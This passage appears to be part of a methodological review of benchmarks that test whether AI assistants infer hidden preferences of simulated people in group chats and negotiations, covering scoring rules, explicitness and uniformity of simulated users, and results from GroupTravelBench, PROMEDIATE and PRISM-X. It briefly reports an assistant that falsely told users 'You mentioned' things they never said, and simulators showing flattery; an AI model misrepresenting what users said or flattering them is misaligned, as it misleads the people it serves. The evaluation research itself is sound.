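| | Weaker system (*g* = 0.4) | Better system (*g* = 0.6) | Lead of the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open dialogues (*e* = 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 4 points |
| Reserved dialogues (*e* = 0.3) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 14 points |

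The weaker system scores 30 points higher on the open dialogues, although its skill hasn't changed. If simulated people speak as they do in the open dialogues and real people speak as they do in the other set, a simulated test would overstate the weaker system's score by 30 points. The better system gains only 20 points on the open dialogues, so its score would be overstated less.

Open dialogues also make the two systems harder to tell apart. If each system is tested on different participants, the expected lead becomes statistically significant at the 5% level with about 430 participants per system in open dialogues, compared with about 90 in reserved ones.

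The effect is larger for whole groups. If errors are independent, the weaker system gets all four members of a group right with probability 0.88⁴, or about 0.60, in the open dialogues and 0.58⁴, or about 0.11, in the reserved ones. An assistant that gets most groups right in open dialogues could therefore fail on nearly nine in ten reserved groups.

Real errors probably aren't independent. If one friend admits that money is tight, others may find it easier to say so too, and the system's successes would then cluster in the same groups. Skill may also vary, because the preferences that people keep to themselves even in an open group may be the hardest to guess. A researcher can avoid relying on the model's assumptions by reporting accuracy separately for participants who never state their priority.

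### How uniformity helps

Explicitness raises *e*. Uniformity can raise *g*, even if nobody states anything openly.

Simulated participants may all signal the strength of a preference in the same way. If every one of them says "I'd lean towards" for a strong wish and "could be nice" for a weak one, a system can learn this once and apply it to everyone. Among real friends, "could be nice" might be a polite remark from Maya but the strongest request another friend ever makes, so the system would have to learn how each person talks.

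Stereotyped profiles also help a system score well, because it can guess them from the persona. If every graduate student in a benchmark worries about money, the system can get the fourth friend right without reading the chat. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of whether assistants pick up users' unstated preferences, models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against one.

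A system can also get the right answer by assuming that others want what it wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between language models over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer, with hidden points for each issue. They then gave the transcripts to a model that hadn't taken part but had a stake of its own. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own stake matched the negotiator's hidden priorities, but 51.6% of the time when its stake was inverted and the transcripts were the same. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for similar and opposed preferences, since a benchmark whose characters all want similar things will overstate how well a system understands them.

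### Checks that make a score interpretable

The easiest way to detect guessable profiles is to run the test without the dialogue. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) does this with users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Models predicted 14 preferences in each of two contexts from the character's name and profile, from an anonymised profile, or from nothing. For every user, they were most accurate when given the name. Random guessing would get 45.2% right because each preference has few possible settings.

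*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) reports a similar baseline for household robots. Its method, which asks a simulated user questions, chose the preferred action in 83.3% of kitchen tasks and 47.8% of tidying tasks. With no information about the user, the same models chose it in 50.3% and 28.0%, so the questions added 33 and about 20 percentage points. Hyk and Saisubramanian note that the test measures whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profiles resemble real people's preferences.

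This baseline can't correct for explicitness. Suppose that the weaker system in the invented example has no skill at reading hints, and its *g* of 0.4 comes entirely from guessing based on the persona. A common correction divides the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain:

(0.88 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.80.

The corrected score of 0.80 equals *e*, the share of participants who stated their priority openly. It therefore measures only how open the participants were, though it looks like a good result.

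A model's answers can also be compared with those of a human who reads the same transcript. In the campsite negotiations, the human expert did better than the model that Chawla and colleagues trained, so at least some of the model's errors were avoidable. When people fail too, the preference may be unrecoverable from the transcript, but a model might notice patterns that people miss, and one expert is a small sample. Several readers who all give the same wrong answer would be a stronger sign that the dialogue is misleading.

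The third check is a penalty for invented preferences. Without one, a system can score well by listing everything a person might want. In a shopping test from *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), a baseline predicted that every user would shop in all 11 product categories. It found every category that users shopped in, but only 26.6% of its predictions were correct.

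Simulated participants can hide such inventions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes an assistant that began every question with "You mentioned" though the user had mentioned nothing of the kind. The simulated user accepted the false premise, so the assistant never learned to stop. Hyk and Saisubramanian guard against inventions by the simulated user itself by instructing it never to invent preferences outside its profile.

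In a group, the penalty should also cover real preferences credited to the wrong person. If an assistant reports that Maya is short of money when someone else in the group is, it has made two errors, because it has invented a preference for Maya and missed the other person's. In *PersonaMem-v2*, models inferred users' own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's.

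A strict penalty can be unfair when the profile is incomplete. If the fourth friend says he loves night trains, a system that reports this is correct, even though his profile doesn't mention trains. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu and colleagues faced the same problem when conversations produced real disagreements that nobody had planted. They left these out of the F1 score and counted them separately.

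### Choosing a scoring rule

Different scoring rules can rank the same answers differently. Suppose the fourth friend's profile ranks cost first, then dates, location and food. System A answers dates, cost, location, food. System B answers cost, food, location, dates.

*Exact match* gives credit only for a completely correct order, so both systems score zero. *Top-1 accuracy* checks only the first item, so B is right and A is wrong. *Rank correlation* looks at every pair of items. A common version, Kendall's tau, is

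tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A gets five of the six pairs right and scores 0.67. B gets three right and three wrong, so it scores 0. B's answer is more useful if the group needs to know what would make the fourth friend drop out, but A's is better for finding trade-offs across several issues.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how good a system looks. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* reports that, on the campsite data, its prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% on exact match, 63.0% on top-1 accuracy and 70.9% on NDCG, a ranking score that gives partial credit and more weight to the top of the list. Random answers score 16.6%, 34.0% and 49.8% respectively, so each result should be compared with its own baseline.

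*Recall* is the share of a participant's preferences that the system found. It suits profiles that list wants and refusals instead of rankings, and it shows whether the system missed something important, such as an allergy. *Precision* is the share of reported preferences that are correct, so it falls when the system invents preferences. F1 combines the two into one score.

None of these rules gives a system credit for recognizing when the evidence is weak, but a measure of *calibration* does. A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure that rewards calibration, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the invented case where 60% of participants with the same messages care about cost,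 a system that answers "cost" with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.24, while one that claims certainty has an expected score of 0.40. Both would have the same top-1 accuracy, although only the first has a reason to ask the fourth friend a question.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average without showing which of its answers are likely to be right. In the negotiations that Li and colleagues studied, the model's confidence averaged about 0.53, and it named the right top priority about 54% of the time. But its average confidence was 0.537 when it was right and 0.520 when it was wrong, a difference too small for an assistant to use in deciding whom to ask.

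### Simulated choosers without language

Researchers who want to test only the inference method can replace the conversation with a numerical simulated chooser, which is a list of weights and a rule for picking between options. The weights, or preference vector, specify how much the chooser values each feature. The chooser has no persona from which its preferences could be guessed, and it always uses the weights it was given.

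Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used such choosers alongside experiments with about 900 people. Each chooser cared about two or three of ten features, such as the humour or suspense of a film, and made 20 choices between pairs of options. The probability of picking option A over option B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (value of A − value of B))),

where an option's value is the sum of its features multiplied by the chooser's weights. The chooser usually picks the option it values more, but sometimes picks the other when the two are close.

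Even here, the choices don't fully reveal the weights. Two options usually differ in several ways, so someone who picks a funny, suspenseful film over a dull drama might care about either quality. But because the researcher knows the choice rule exactly, they can calculate how much any set of choices reveals about the weights, which is much harder with dialogue.

The simulation was broadly right but often overstated the benefits. One version of the method shows people the preferences it has inferred and lets them correct the strength of each. On moral dilemmas, this raised the accuracy of predicted choices by 5.7 points for simulated choosers and 2.3 points for people. The gain for people comes from settings that the researchers tuned afterwards, and with the simulation's settings it was only 1.1 points and not statistically significant. With matching settings, the simulated gain was larger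 than the human gain in five of the paper's six such comparisons across dilemmas and films.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may systematically overstate or understate some preferences, while the simulated choosers made only random errors. Numerical choosers can therefore inflate results even without dialogue. They also can't show whether a system would understand a phrase like "a bit far out", because they produce no language.

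## Benchmarks that use simulated groups with hidden preferences

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can plan a trip for a group whose members want different things. Language models play the travellers, in groups of two to six such as couples, college roommates and families with grandparents. The assistant talks to all of them in one group chat, looks up trains, attractions and opening hours, and then writes a single itinerary. It may ask the travellers questions, so the benchmark tests how well it elicits their preferences.

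The benchmark has 650 tasks with 2,748 travellers, each with a hidden table of about 23 preferences. Apart from limits on spending and daily activity, every preference has one of four strengths: *must*, *prefer*, *avoid* or *reject*. In the paper's sample table, a boyfriend on a week's beach trip will spend at most 6,800 yuan, insists on flying, would rather avoid luxury hotels and refuses to visit Nanshan Temple. An itinerary gains two points for each *must* it satisfies and one for each *prefer*. It loses two points for each *reject* it violates and one for each *avoid*.

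### How profiles vary within a group

Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote the tables from anonymised profiles of real people and lists of real attractions, foods and fares. If it had written every table separately, a couple would have had no more in common than two strangers. Cheng and colleagues therefore used three methods:

- *Independent*: the model writes the whole table from scratch, as it does for the first member of each group.
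- *Copy with moderate changes*: the traveller takes over another member's budget, transport preferences, daily pace and hotel class, and the model writes new preferences for each city.
- *Copy with minor changes*: the traveller also takes over the other member's favourite types of sights and food, and the model changes only the named places and dishes.

Even with copying, 77.4% of the tasks contain at least one conflict between travellers, most often about food. The average is 7.5 conflicts per task.

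Cheng and colleagues argue that close groups almost never clash over money, transport or hotel class, because people who did would not travel together. They give no data for this. The benchmark gives everyone in a couple or parent-child family the same budget, so the important case of a friend who can't afford the hotel the others want can appear only in looser groups, such as roommates. An assistant that has learned one partner's budget can also fill in the other's without asking.

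### One preference in three tables

Each traveller opens the chat with a message that reveals one to three preferences and is instructed not to volunteer any more after that. Travellers answer when the assistant addresses them by name and object when a proposal violates one of their *must* or *reject* preferences. They may also ask the assistant for facts, such as a ticket price, about things they have already mentioned. Otherwise they stay silent.

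The software keeps three tables for each traveller: the original profile, the assistant's current estimate, and the profile after any compromises. Suppose the fourth friend from the earlier trip example joins such a chat with a limit of 3,000 yuan. (The numbers are invented.) He first mentions only that he would like to see the old town. When the assistant asks about his budget, he says he personally can pay at most 3,000 yuan. The hotel the others want would bring his share to 3,300 yuan, so the assistant asks whether he could pay that much, and he agrees.

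| Moment | Original | Assistant's estimate | After compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message | 3,000 | blank | 3,000 |
| He states his limit | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| He agrees to pay more | 3,000 | 3,300, if the assistant notices | 3,300 |

The model playing him adds a hidden code to his last message, and the software uses the code to update the third table. The assistant sees only the sentence in which he agrees. If the assistant leaves his limit at 3,000, it gets no credit, even though 3,000 was his assigned preference.

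The main score for elicitation is called preference completeness:

completeness = 100 × (preferences the assistant recorded correctly) / (preferences in the tables after compromise).

For a list, such as foods to avoid, each matching item counts. A number, such as a budget, has to match exactly. Both totals cover the whole group, so the assistant can score well even if it ignored one member.

Compromises were rare. The assistant that negotiated most obtained 0.65 per task, while a typical task has about 97 preferences. Completeness therefore mostly measures how much of the original profiles an assistant recovered.

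### What the assistants found

Cheng and colleagues ran each of nine models three times on every task. The table gives each model's average completeness and the number of conversation rounds it used, out of a maximum of 15 to 25.

| Model | Completeness | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 26% | 3.3 |
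| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 22% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 21% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 18% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 4.2 |

Most of the assistants hardly talked to the travellers. Qwen3-30B averaged half a round of dialogue, so it usually planned the trip from little more than the opening messages. Those messages reveal between 4% and 13% of a typical profile, yet it scored 18%. The difference must have come from the few answers it got or from guesses. Its score is the paper's closest equivalent to a baseline without dialogue, and the scores between 21% and 31% look poor against it.

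GPT-5.1's result is harder to explain. It used more rounds than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but found half as many preferences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only DeepSeek-V4-Pro used extended reasoning. An AI judge still gave GPT-5.1's conduct 85.2 out of 100, the second-highest rating. The judge rated things such as whether questions were natural and well aimed, and its instructions left preference matching to the automatic checks. Someone who only read the chats might also have thought that GPT-5.1 was doing well.

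Completeness also fell as groups grew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 76% of the preferences in pairs but 57% in groups of six, and the other models all ended up at about 25%.

Some of the low scores may reflect failed searches more than poor understanding of people. Qwen3.5-Plus finished an itinerary in only 73.2% of its runs, and it often failed because it kept repeating the same search. Cheng and colleagues dropped several other models because they couldn't produce valid search requests or kept repeating them. When a model fails this way, the benchmark can't measure whether it would have asked good questions.

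### How the rules shape the score

Cheng and colleagues banned the simulated travellers from volunteering preferences so that talkative ones wouldn't do the assistant's work. As a result, a preference will usually stay hidden unless someone asks about it. People planning a real trip often say what they want without being asked, so an assistant that scores 31% on this benchmark might learn much more from a real group.

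Once the assistant asks, the rules have the opposite effect, and the travellers must quote their preferences in full and copy the names of places and dishes word for word. Asked about money, the fourth friend would state his exact limit, and he could not avoid the subject by calling a hotel "a bit far out". Explicitness, which greatly affected accuracy in the invented example of open and reserved dialogues, is therefore close to zero before a question and close to its maximum after it. As a result, the score depends mostly on whether the assistant asked about the right things and very little on whether it can infer preferences from hints.

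The strength of a preference is almost as easy to read. A traveller has to express a *must* with phrases such as "definitely" or "my bottom line", and a *prefer* with phrases such as "preferably" or "if possible". The assistant's own instructions list nearly the same phrases and the strength of each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays every traveller at temperature 0, which makes it choose its most likely wording each time. The assistant can therefore look up how strongly a traveller feels without learning how each person talks.

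The completeness score does not penalise false guesses, because it is a form of recall and the paper reports no precision. An assistant could list all four means of transport under all four strengths for every traveller and get full marks for transport. Guessing famous sights would be less effective, but it would never lower the score. An invented preference can still do harm if it leads the assistant to write a worse itinerary. The AI judge checks for fabricated prices, places and times, but not for invented preferences. Cheng and colleagues instruct the assistant to leave unmentioned preferences blank, and there is no sign that any model raised its score by guessing.

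DeepSeek-V4-Pro's win is also open to doubt because it belongs to the same family as the model that plays the travellers, and a model may phrase questions in ways that other models in its family answer more fully. Its lead of 33 percentage points is much larger than any other gap in the table. Cheng and colleagues compared stored search results with live ones, and the AI judge's ratings with people's, but they did not test a different model as the travellers. The strict answering rules probably limit any family advantage, since every assistant gets the same word-for-word reply to the same question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also searched more and negotiated more compromises than the others, so it may just be a more persistent planner. Running even 50 of the tasks with travellers played by a different company's model would help to show whether the family link matters.

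### Mediating a negotiation

In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu and colleagues also gave simulated people exact hidden preferences, but tested an AI mediator that tries to bring a group closer to agreement. They took six cases from teaching material by Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one, six parties argue over how to share a river during a drought. In another, a health insurer and a drug company negotiate a contract for a new antidepressant. Each party starts with a ranking of the options on every issue. For example, a party may prefer a two-year contract to a five-year one.

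Claude Sonnet 4 played all the negotiators. The researchers gave them one of three conflict styles:

- *Competing* negotiators take firm positions and put their own interests first.
- *Avoiding* negotiators sidestep contentious topics and settle the easy ones first.
- *Accommodating* negotiators are open to other people's views and willing to give way.

The members of a group either all had the same assigned negotiating style or had none, so the benchmark has no group in which three people push hard and a fourth keeps quiet. Style had a larger effect than mediation. Without a mediator, agreement rose by 18.7 points on a 100-point scale among accommodating negotiators and by 6.8 points among competing ones. The better of two mediators added about 4 points to each figure, but avoiding negotiators did worse with either mediator than with none.

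Three annotators gave 200 of the conversations an average of 4.35 out of 5 for naturalness, and twelve student volunteers gave another sample 4.18. These ratings show that the text reads well, but the raters weren't comparing it with transcripts of real negotiations, so people might still negotiate quite differently.

To measure agreement, GPT-4.1 extracts the speaker's attitude to any topic mentioned in each message, for example that Lee wants a shorter or more flexible contract. It then rates how much each pair of negotiators agrees. Annotators checked 200 of the extracted attitudes and judged 83.5% correct, 11% wrong and 5.5% doubtful. Most of the errors were attitudes that GPT-4.1 had made up.

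The 83.5% measures how often annotators judged that the extractor had read a message correctly, not how often it recovered the hidden rankings. Suppose a negotiator privately ranks a five-year contract first but demands a two-year one to win a better price. The annotators would mark "wants two years" as correct because it matches the message, even though it reverses the assigned preference. A note can also be accurate without revealing which option the speaker ranks first, as when it records a vague remark such as "the contract length has to work for us."

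The tracker also starts with the assigned rankings. It keeps a negotiator's assigned attitude to a topic until the negotiator mentions that topic, so part of what it records never came from the conversation. This is reasonable for following how agreement develops. Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that could handle options invented during the talks, and they point out that a person's private view may differ from the attitude that others perceive. But *PROMEDIATE* therefore doesn't test whether a system can infer the rankings, even though it contains everything needed for such a test. A researcher could withhold the rankings, have a system reconstruct them from the transcript and score the result with a rank correlation.

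In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues compared models' accuracy on two tasks after a two-person negotiation. The models correctly named their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, and correctly predicted what their partner had guessed about theirs 72.5% of the time. So the models often agreed on what the conversation suggested about a hidden priority, even when the conversation was misleading.

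### Other tests of what simulated people want

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* scores inferences against hidden profiles in a six-party negotiation over the construction of a sports facility. The negotiation has five issues and 720 possible deals, and each party has a private number of points for every option. The leader of the talks tries to estimate the other parties' points without ever seeing them.

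To do this, the leader keeps a list of possible preference tables for each party, with a probability for each table. When a party says that an issue matters to it, GPT-4.1 converts the remark into a signal, and the method calculates how likely each table makes that signal:

P(the party stresses issue *x*) = weight of issue *x* / total weight of all issues.

If one table puts half of a party's weight on cost and another puts a quarter on it, a remark about cost is twice as likely under the first. After such a remark, the leader raises the probability of the first table accordingly, and also considers how well each table fits the party's offers.

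Across 500 negotiations per method, the mean squared error was 159 with remarks and offers combined (a typical error of about 12.6 points), 189 with offers alone (13.7 points), and 163 when GPT-4.1 estimated the points directly (12.8 points). The remarks therefore added some information, but errors differed widely between parties. GPT-4.1's direct estimates had a much lower mean squared error than the combined method for the environmental group (129 against 201) and a much higher one for the union (185 against 120).

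Better estimates didn't reliably produce better deals. When only the leader estimated preferences, all six parties agreed in 46% of negotiations with the combined method, 45% with offers alone and 40% with direct estimates. The method with the largest errors did about as well as the one with the smallest. The combined method relies on people being broadly truthful, so if the fourth friend called a hotel "a bit far out", it would rate location as important to him.

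Two other benchmarks use finished transcripts, so they are closer to passive inference, but both involve only pairs. In one, *Mind or Message?*, outside readers identified a negotiator's top priority 53.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The negotiators themselves did no better, at 51.2%, so taking part without a chance to question the other side in private seems to have given them no extra insight. When Li and colleagues rewrote a negotiator's messages in an accommodating tone without changing any offer, accuracy was slightly lower than for an assertive tone (47.2% compared with 52.5%).

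The other is *Illusion of Alignment*, the test by Liu and colleagues in which models write multiple-choice questions to expose planted disagreements between two colleagues. The nine models had F1 scores between 28% and 49.5% on that task, but only between 22% and 34% when they listed the disagreements directly. Writing questions may be easier because a good question only has to expose a disagreement, so the model needn't work out what each person thinks. Unlike *GroupTravelBench*, this test penalizes false guesses, because a question that both colleagues answer the same way lowers the model's precision.

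This benchmark, too, may favor the model used to build it. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialogues, judged the answers and came first among the nine models on the question-writing task. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro and two trained annotators check the quality of the dialogues, which is more than most benchmark designers do, but that check can't show whether GPT-5.4 is better at spotting the kinds of disagreement it would plant itself. When the models had to list disagreements directly, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 33.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.2%, so any advantage GPT-5.4 had was not enough to put it first on that task.

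*AgentSense* (2024) extends something like passive inference to larger groups. Models act out social scenes adapted from scripts, and each character has goals and private information. The characters have to infer one another's private information without asking about it, then answer multiple-choice questions. These questions are easy to score, but they reveal what to look for, and a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without having understood the conversation. The private information need not be a preference. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) tests ways of improving social skills using only the benchmark's 730 two-person scenes, which come from 146 templates.

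Several benchmarks from 2026 simulate groups whose members have private notes, but they don score how well a model infers preferences. *MuPPET* tests privacy with 562 group chats. Each member has notes on their constraints and priorities, which could also serve as an answer key for testing whether a model can infer preferences just by reading the chat. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how well 26 models follow instructions, protect privacy and coordinate when several users want conflicting things.

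*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing elicitation. In its 160 workplace scenarios, three to five models each hold private facts and must get others from their colleagues. In one scenario, a manager needs to know the earliest legal date for layoffs, while the personnel officer must not reveal which employee is on protected leave. The score for asking counts only deliberate questions to the right person, not facts that someone happens to mention. The best model, GPT-5, reached 62% on a combined score for asking, sharing, speed and privacy. All the models were poor at seeking information, which is consistent with the short conversations in *GroupTravelBench*.

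None of these benchmarks tests whether a system can read a finished conversation among three or more people and correctly describe each person's assigned preferences. An assistant added to an existing group chat faces this task. The real restaurant chats that Lim and colleagues studied have no assigned preference profiles to check a system's answers against.

### What simulation saves

Simulation lets researchers run far more conversations than they could with people. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) directly compared simulated groups with human ones. (Their "hidden profile" is a set of facts scattered among the members of a group, not a list of preferences, and they scored the group's decision.) They recruited 96 people online, in 24 groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and could each earn a bonus of up to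 $2. Their main simulations covered six models and nine scenarios, with 30 sessions for each combination, for a total of 1,620 group conversations. *Illusion of Alignment* also has 1,620 synthetic dialogues, along with a study of 18 real meetings with 43 people.

A simulated conversation can take as long as a real one. Each conversation in *PROMEDIATE* took one to three hours to generate, because every simulated negotiator generates private thoughts before each message. Students need two to three hours for the same cases. The main comparison used 360 conversations, which would take 15 to 45 days to generate one after another. But researchers can run many at once, at any hour, without having to schedule six people.

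Cheng and colleagues give no price per conversation, but a rough calculation shows what drives it. Model providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Suppose a chat has 60 messages of 50 tokens each, and the model reads everything said so far before it writes the next message. It then reads about

50 × 60² / 2 = 90,000 tokens.

If four participants all think before every message, the total is 360,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, this costs about $1.10, plus the cost of the profiles, private thoughts and messages. Paying four people at the rate in the *CaSiNo* campsite negotiations, $2 for about 20 minutes, would cost $8 before bonuses. The saving shrinks in long conversations, because doubling the number of messages quadruples the amount of reading.

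Checking the material can take more human effort than generating it. People reviewed all 160 scenarios in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, and YS and colleagues also released 600 unreviewed scenarios from the same process. In *GroupTravelBench*, programs could check that every attraction exists and that no traveller both demands and rejects the same place, but no program checked whether a real grandmother or roommate would have those preferences.

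Extra runs also add less evidence than a reader might assume from the number of conversations. *GroupTravelBench* tested each model in 1,950 conversations, but these were three runs of the same 650 tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing every traveller. Cheng and colleagues reported run-to-run variation for four assistants, and the average of each assistant's four main scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points across the three runs. Random variation was therefore already small, and more runs would not show how much the scores depend on which model plays the travellers.

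## How simulated people express preferences compared with real people

Simulated participants can make preferences easier to infer by being more explicit or more uniform than real people. *Explicitness* is how directly an utterance states a preference. If someone in a group chat about a trip says "I can't pay more than 3,000 yuan", nobody has to infer their budget. *Uniformity* is how similar participants are in what they say and how they express a preference. If four friends all say "a bit far out" when they mean "too expensive", they are uniform without being explicit. Researchers need to measure the two separately because simulated people could become less explicit and still all sound the same.

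### Real people and their simulated twins

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 530 people from 52 countries with simulated versions of the same people. In 2023, each person had filled in a profile with their demographic details, a description of their values, and a few sentences on how they wanted AI systems to behave. In 2025, they chatted with four language models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. They did this once for each of four subjects: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing.

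The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the same instructions. It chose what to talk about, chatted with the same four models and ranked them. An AI judge rated the messages of the real and simulated users from 1 to 10. The mean scores were:

| Trait | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the profile nearly verbatim | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
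| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Flattery and unwarranted agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |

The first two rows are about explicitness. The simulated people showed more self-disclosure than the real people, which means volunteering values, beliefs and experiences that the request doesn't call for. They also repeated more of their profiles, but that comparison is less fair. The real people had written their profiles two years earlier and had no reason to quote them, whereas GPT-4o had the profile in its prompt and little else to draw on.

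The largest gap was in naturalness, which the judge scored higher for informal, fragmentary or ungrammatical messages. The set-up may explain some of this gap. The people had to type to four chatbots at once, which encourages short messages, while typing takes a language model no effort. A polished message can be evasive, so a low naturalness score doesn't mean that the preference is easy to read.

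### Simulated people give more information, and give it sooner

Two other studies from 2026 found the same tendency with different methods. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations, on subjects from job applications to nutrition, with conversations in which seven simulators attempted the same tasks. Most of the simulators revealed more about their supposed relationships, past actions and plans than the real users did. They also seemed easier to satisfy, as they gave the chatbot much more positive feedback.

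Prompted simulators also wrote much more than real users. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, or about 21 per message. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation as "a human user" and 2,102 words, about 300 per message, when it had a detailed persona. Longer messages can contain more clues about what the writer wants.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) hid the last user message in each of 998 real chats and had GPT-5 write the message the user would most likely have sent. An AI judge scored the real and reconstructed messages from 1 to 5 for how much they resembled a typical user's. Real messages averaged 4.07 and GPT-5's 2.94. The gap was 0.91 points for brevity, 0.90 for informality and 1.56 for information pacing, which is how gradually a message releases information.

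Information pacing is the closest of these measures to explicitness. In the researchers' examples, a message with the lowest score gives the order number, the item, the day of purchase, the fault and the desired remedy all at once. A message with the highest score is "can i return this?" After the second message, an assistant still has to find out what the customer wants.

Jeong and colleagues checked their judge against 30 people, who rated 200 simulated messages on the same scales. The judge's scores correlated well with the human ratings for information pacing (0.75) but less well for informality (0.44). The evidence is therefore stronger for the gap in information pacing, which is also the larger of the two.

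The difference also appears in measures that don't use AI judges. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used word lists and pattern matching to compare 451 people with 31 simulators. Both played customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of the people's. Simulators also tended to give their details up front. UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, included 4.8 names, order numbers and similar details per message, while people included 2.6.

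This matched comparison is especially relevant to preference benchmarks because the people worked from a written brief, much as a simulated participant works from a preference profile. They knew exactly what their customer wanted but still revealed it more slowly than the simulated people did.

However, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. A simulated customer might write "I think I might want to return this item, if that's okay", where the request is clear but its importance is hard to judge. A benchmark that scores the strength of each preference could therefore be harder with such a simulator, unless it prescribes the wording for each strength, as *GroupTravelBench* does.

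### Simulated people resemble one another

To measure uniformity, Kirk and colleagues converted users' messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, they calculated the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the messages differ more. Kirk and colleagues calculated it for every pair of real users on the same subject, then for every pair of simulated users.

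They compared the two sets of distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D is the largest absolute difference, over all distances *x*, between the share of simulated pairs closer than *x* and the share of human pairs closer than *x*.

D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It was above 0.90 for all four subjects, and the simulated users were more alike than the real people. This means that for each subject, there was a distance below which more than 90% of simulated pairs fell, but fewer than 10% of human pairs. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real people's conversations varied most.

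Much of this uniformity came from the choice of topic. The simulated users often picked stock debates such as remote work or universal basic income, and only real people raised abortion, immigration to the UK or recent news. Friends planning a trip already share a topic, so a simulated trip chat might lose less variety than these figures suggest. The embeddings also can't show whether simulated people use the same phrase for the same strength of preference, the kind of uniformity that would help a tested system most.

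There is more direct evidence that simulated people have uniform manners. Zhou and colleagues found polite wording in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. If nearly everyone is polite, politeness reveals little about any individual. A real customer's sudden "This is ridiculous" is a strong clue to what matters to them, and the simulators used less of this accusatory language.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole range of real and simulated users' behaviour. A language model described how the user behaved in each of 5,000 real coding conversations and in simulated versions of them. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them. Two sets of real users were 0.028 apart, where 0 means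 identical, while the closest of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246 from real users. For writing tasks, two sets of real users were 0.020 apart, and the closest simulator, UserLM-8b, was 0.411 from real users.

### Accurate averages and inaccurate individuals

The simulated rankings in *PRISM-X* matched the preferences of the population but not those of individual people. Kirk and colleagues combined all the simulated rankings into one score per model. These scores correlated almost perfectly with the scores from real people (*r* = 0.98) and put the four models in the same order. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and a second version of the simulation reached 0.99 despite swapping the top two.

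Simulated twins ranked the four models quite differently from the people they were based on. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, was only 0.11 between a person's ranking and their twin's. It averaged 0.57 between the ranking a person gave directly and one the researchers derived from that person's ratings of the models. A person's two rankings therefore agreed on the order of about 79% of model pairs, while the person's and twin's rankings agreed on about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The twin picked the person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

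The simulated users' bias towards the first option helps explain how both results can be true. They favoured the model listed first in the prompt in 44.9% of rounds and the one listed last in 7.2%. Real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order each time, so the bias cancelled out over hundreds of rankings but still distorted individual rankings.

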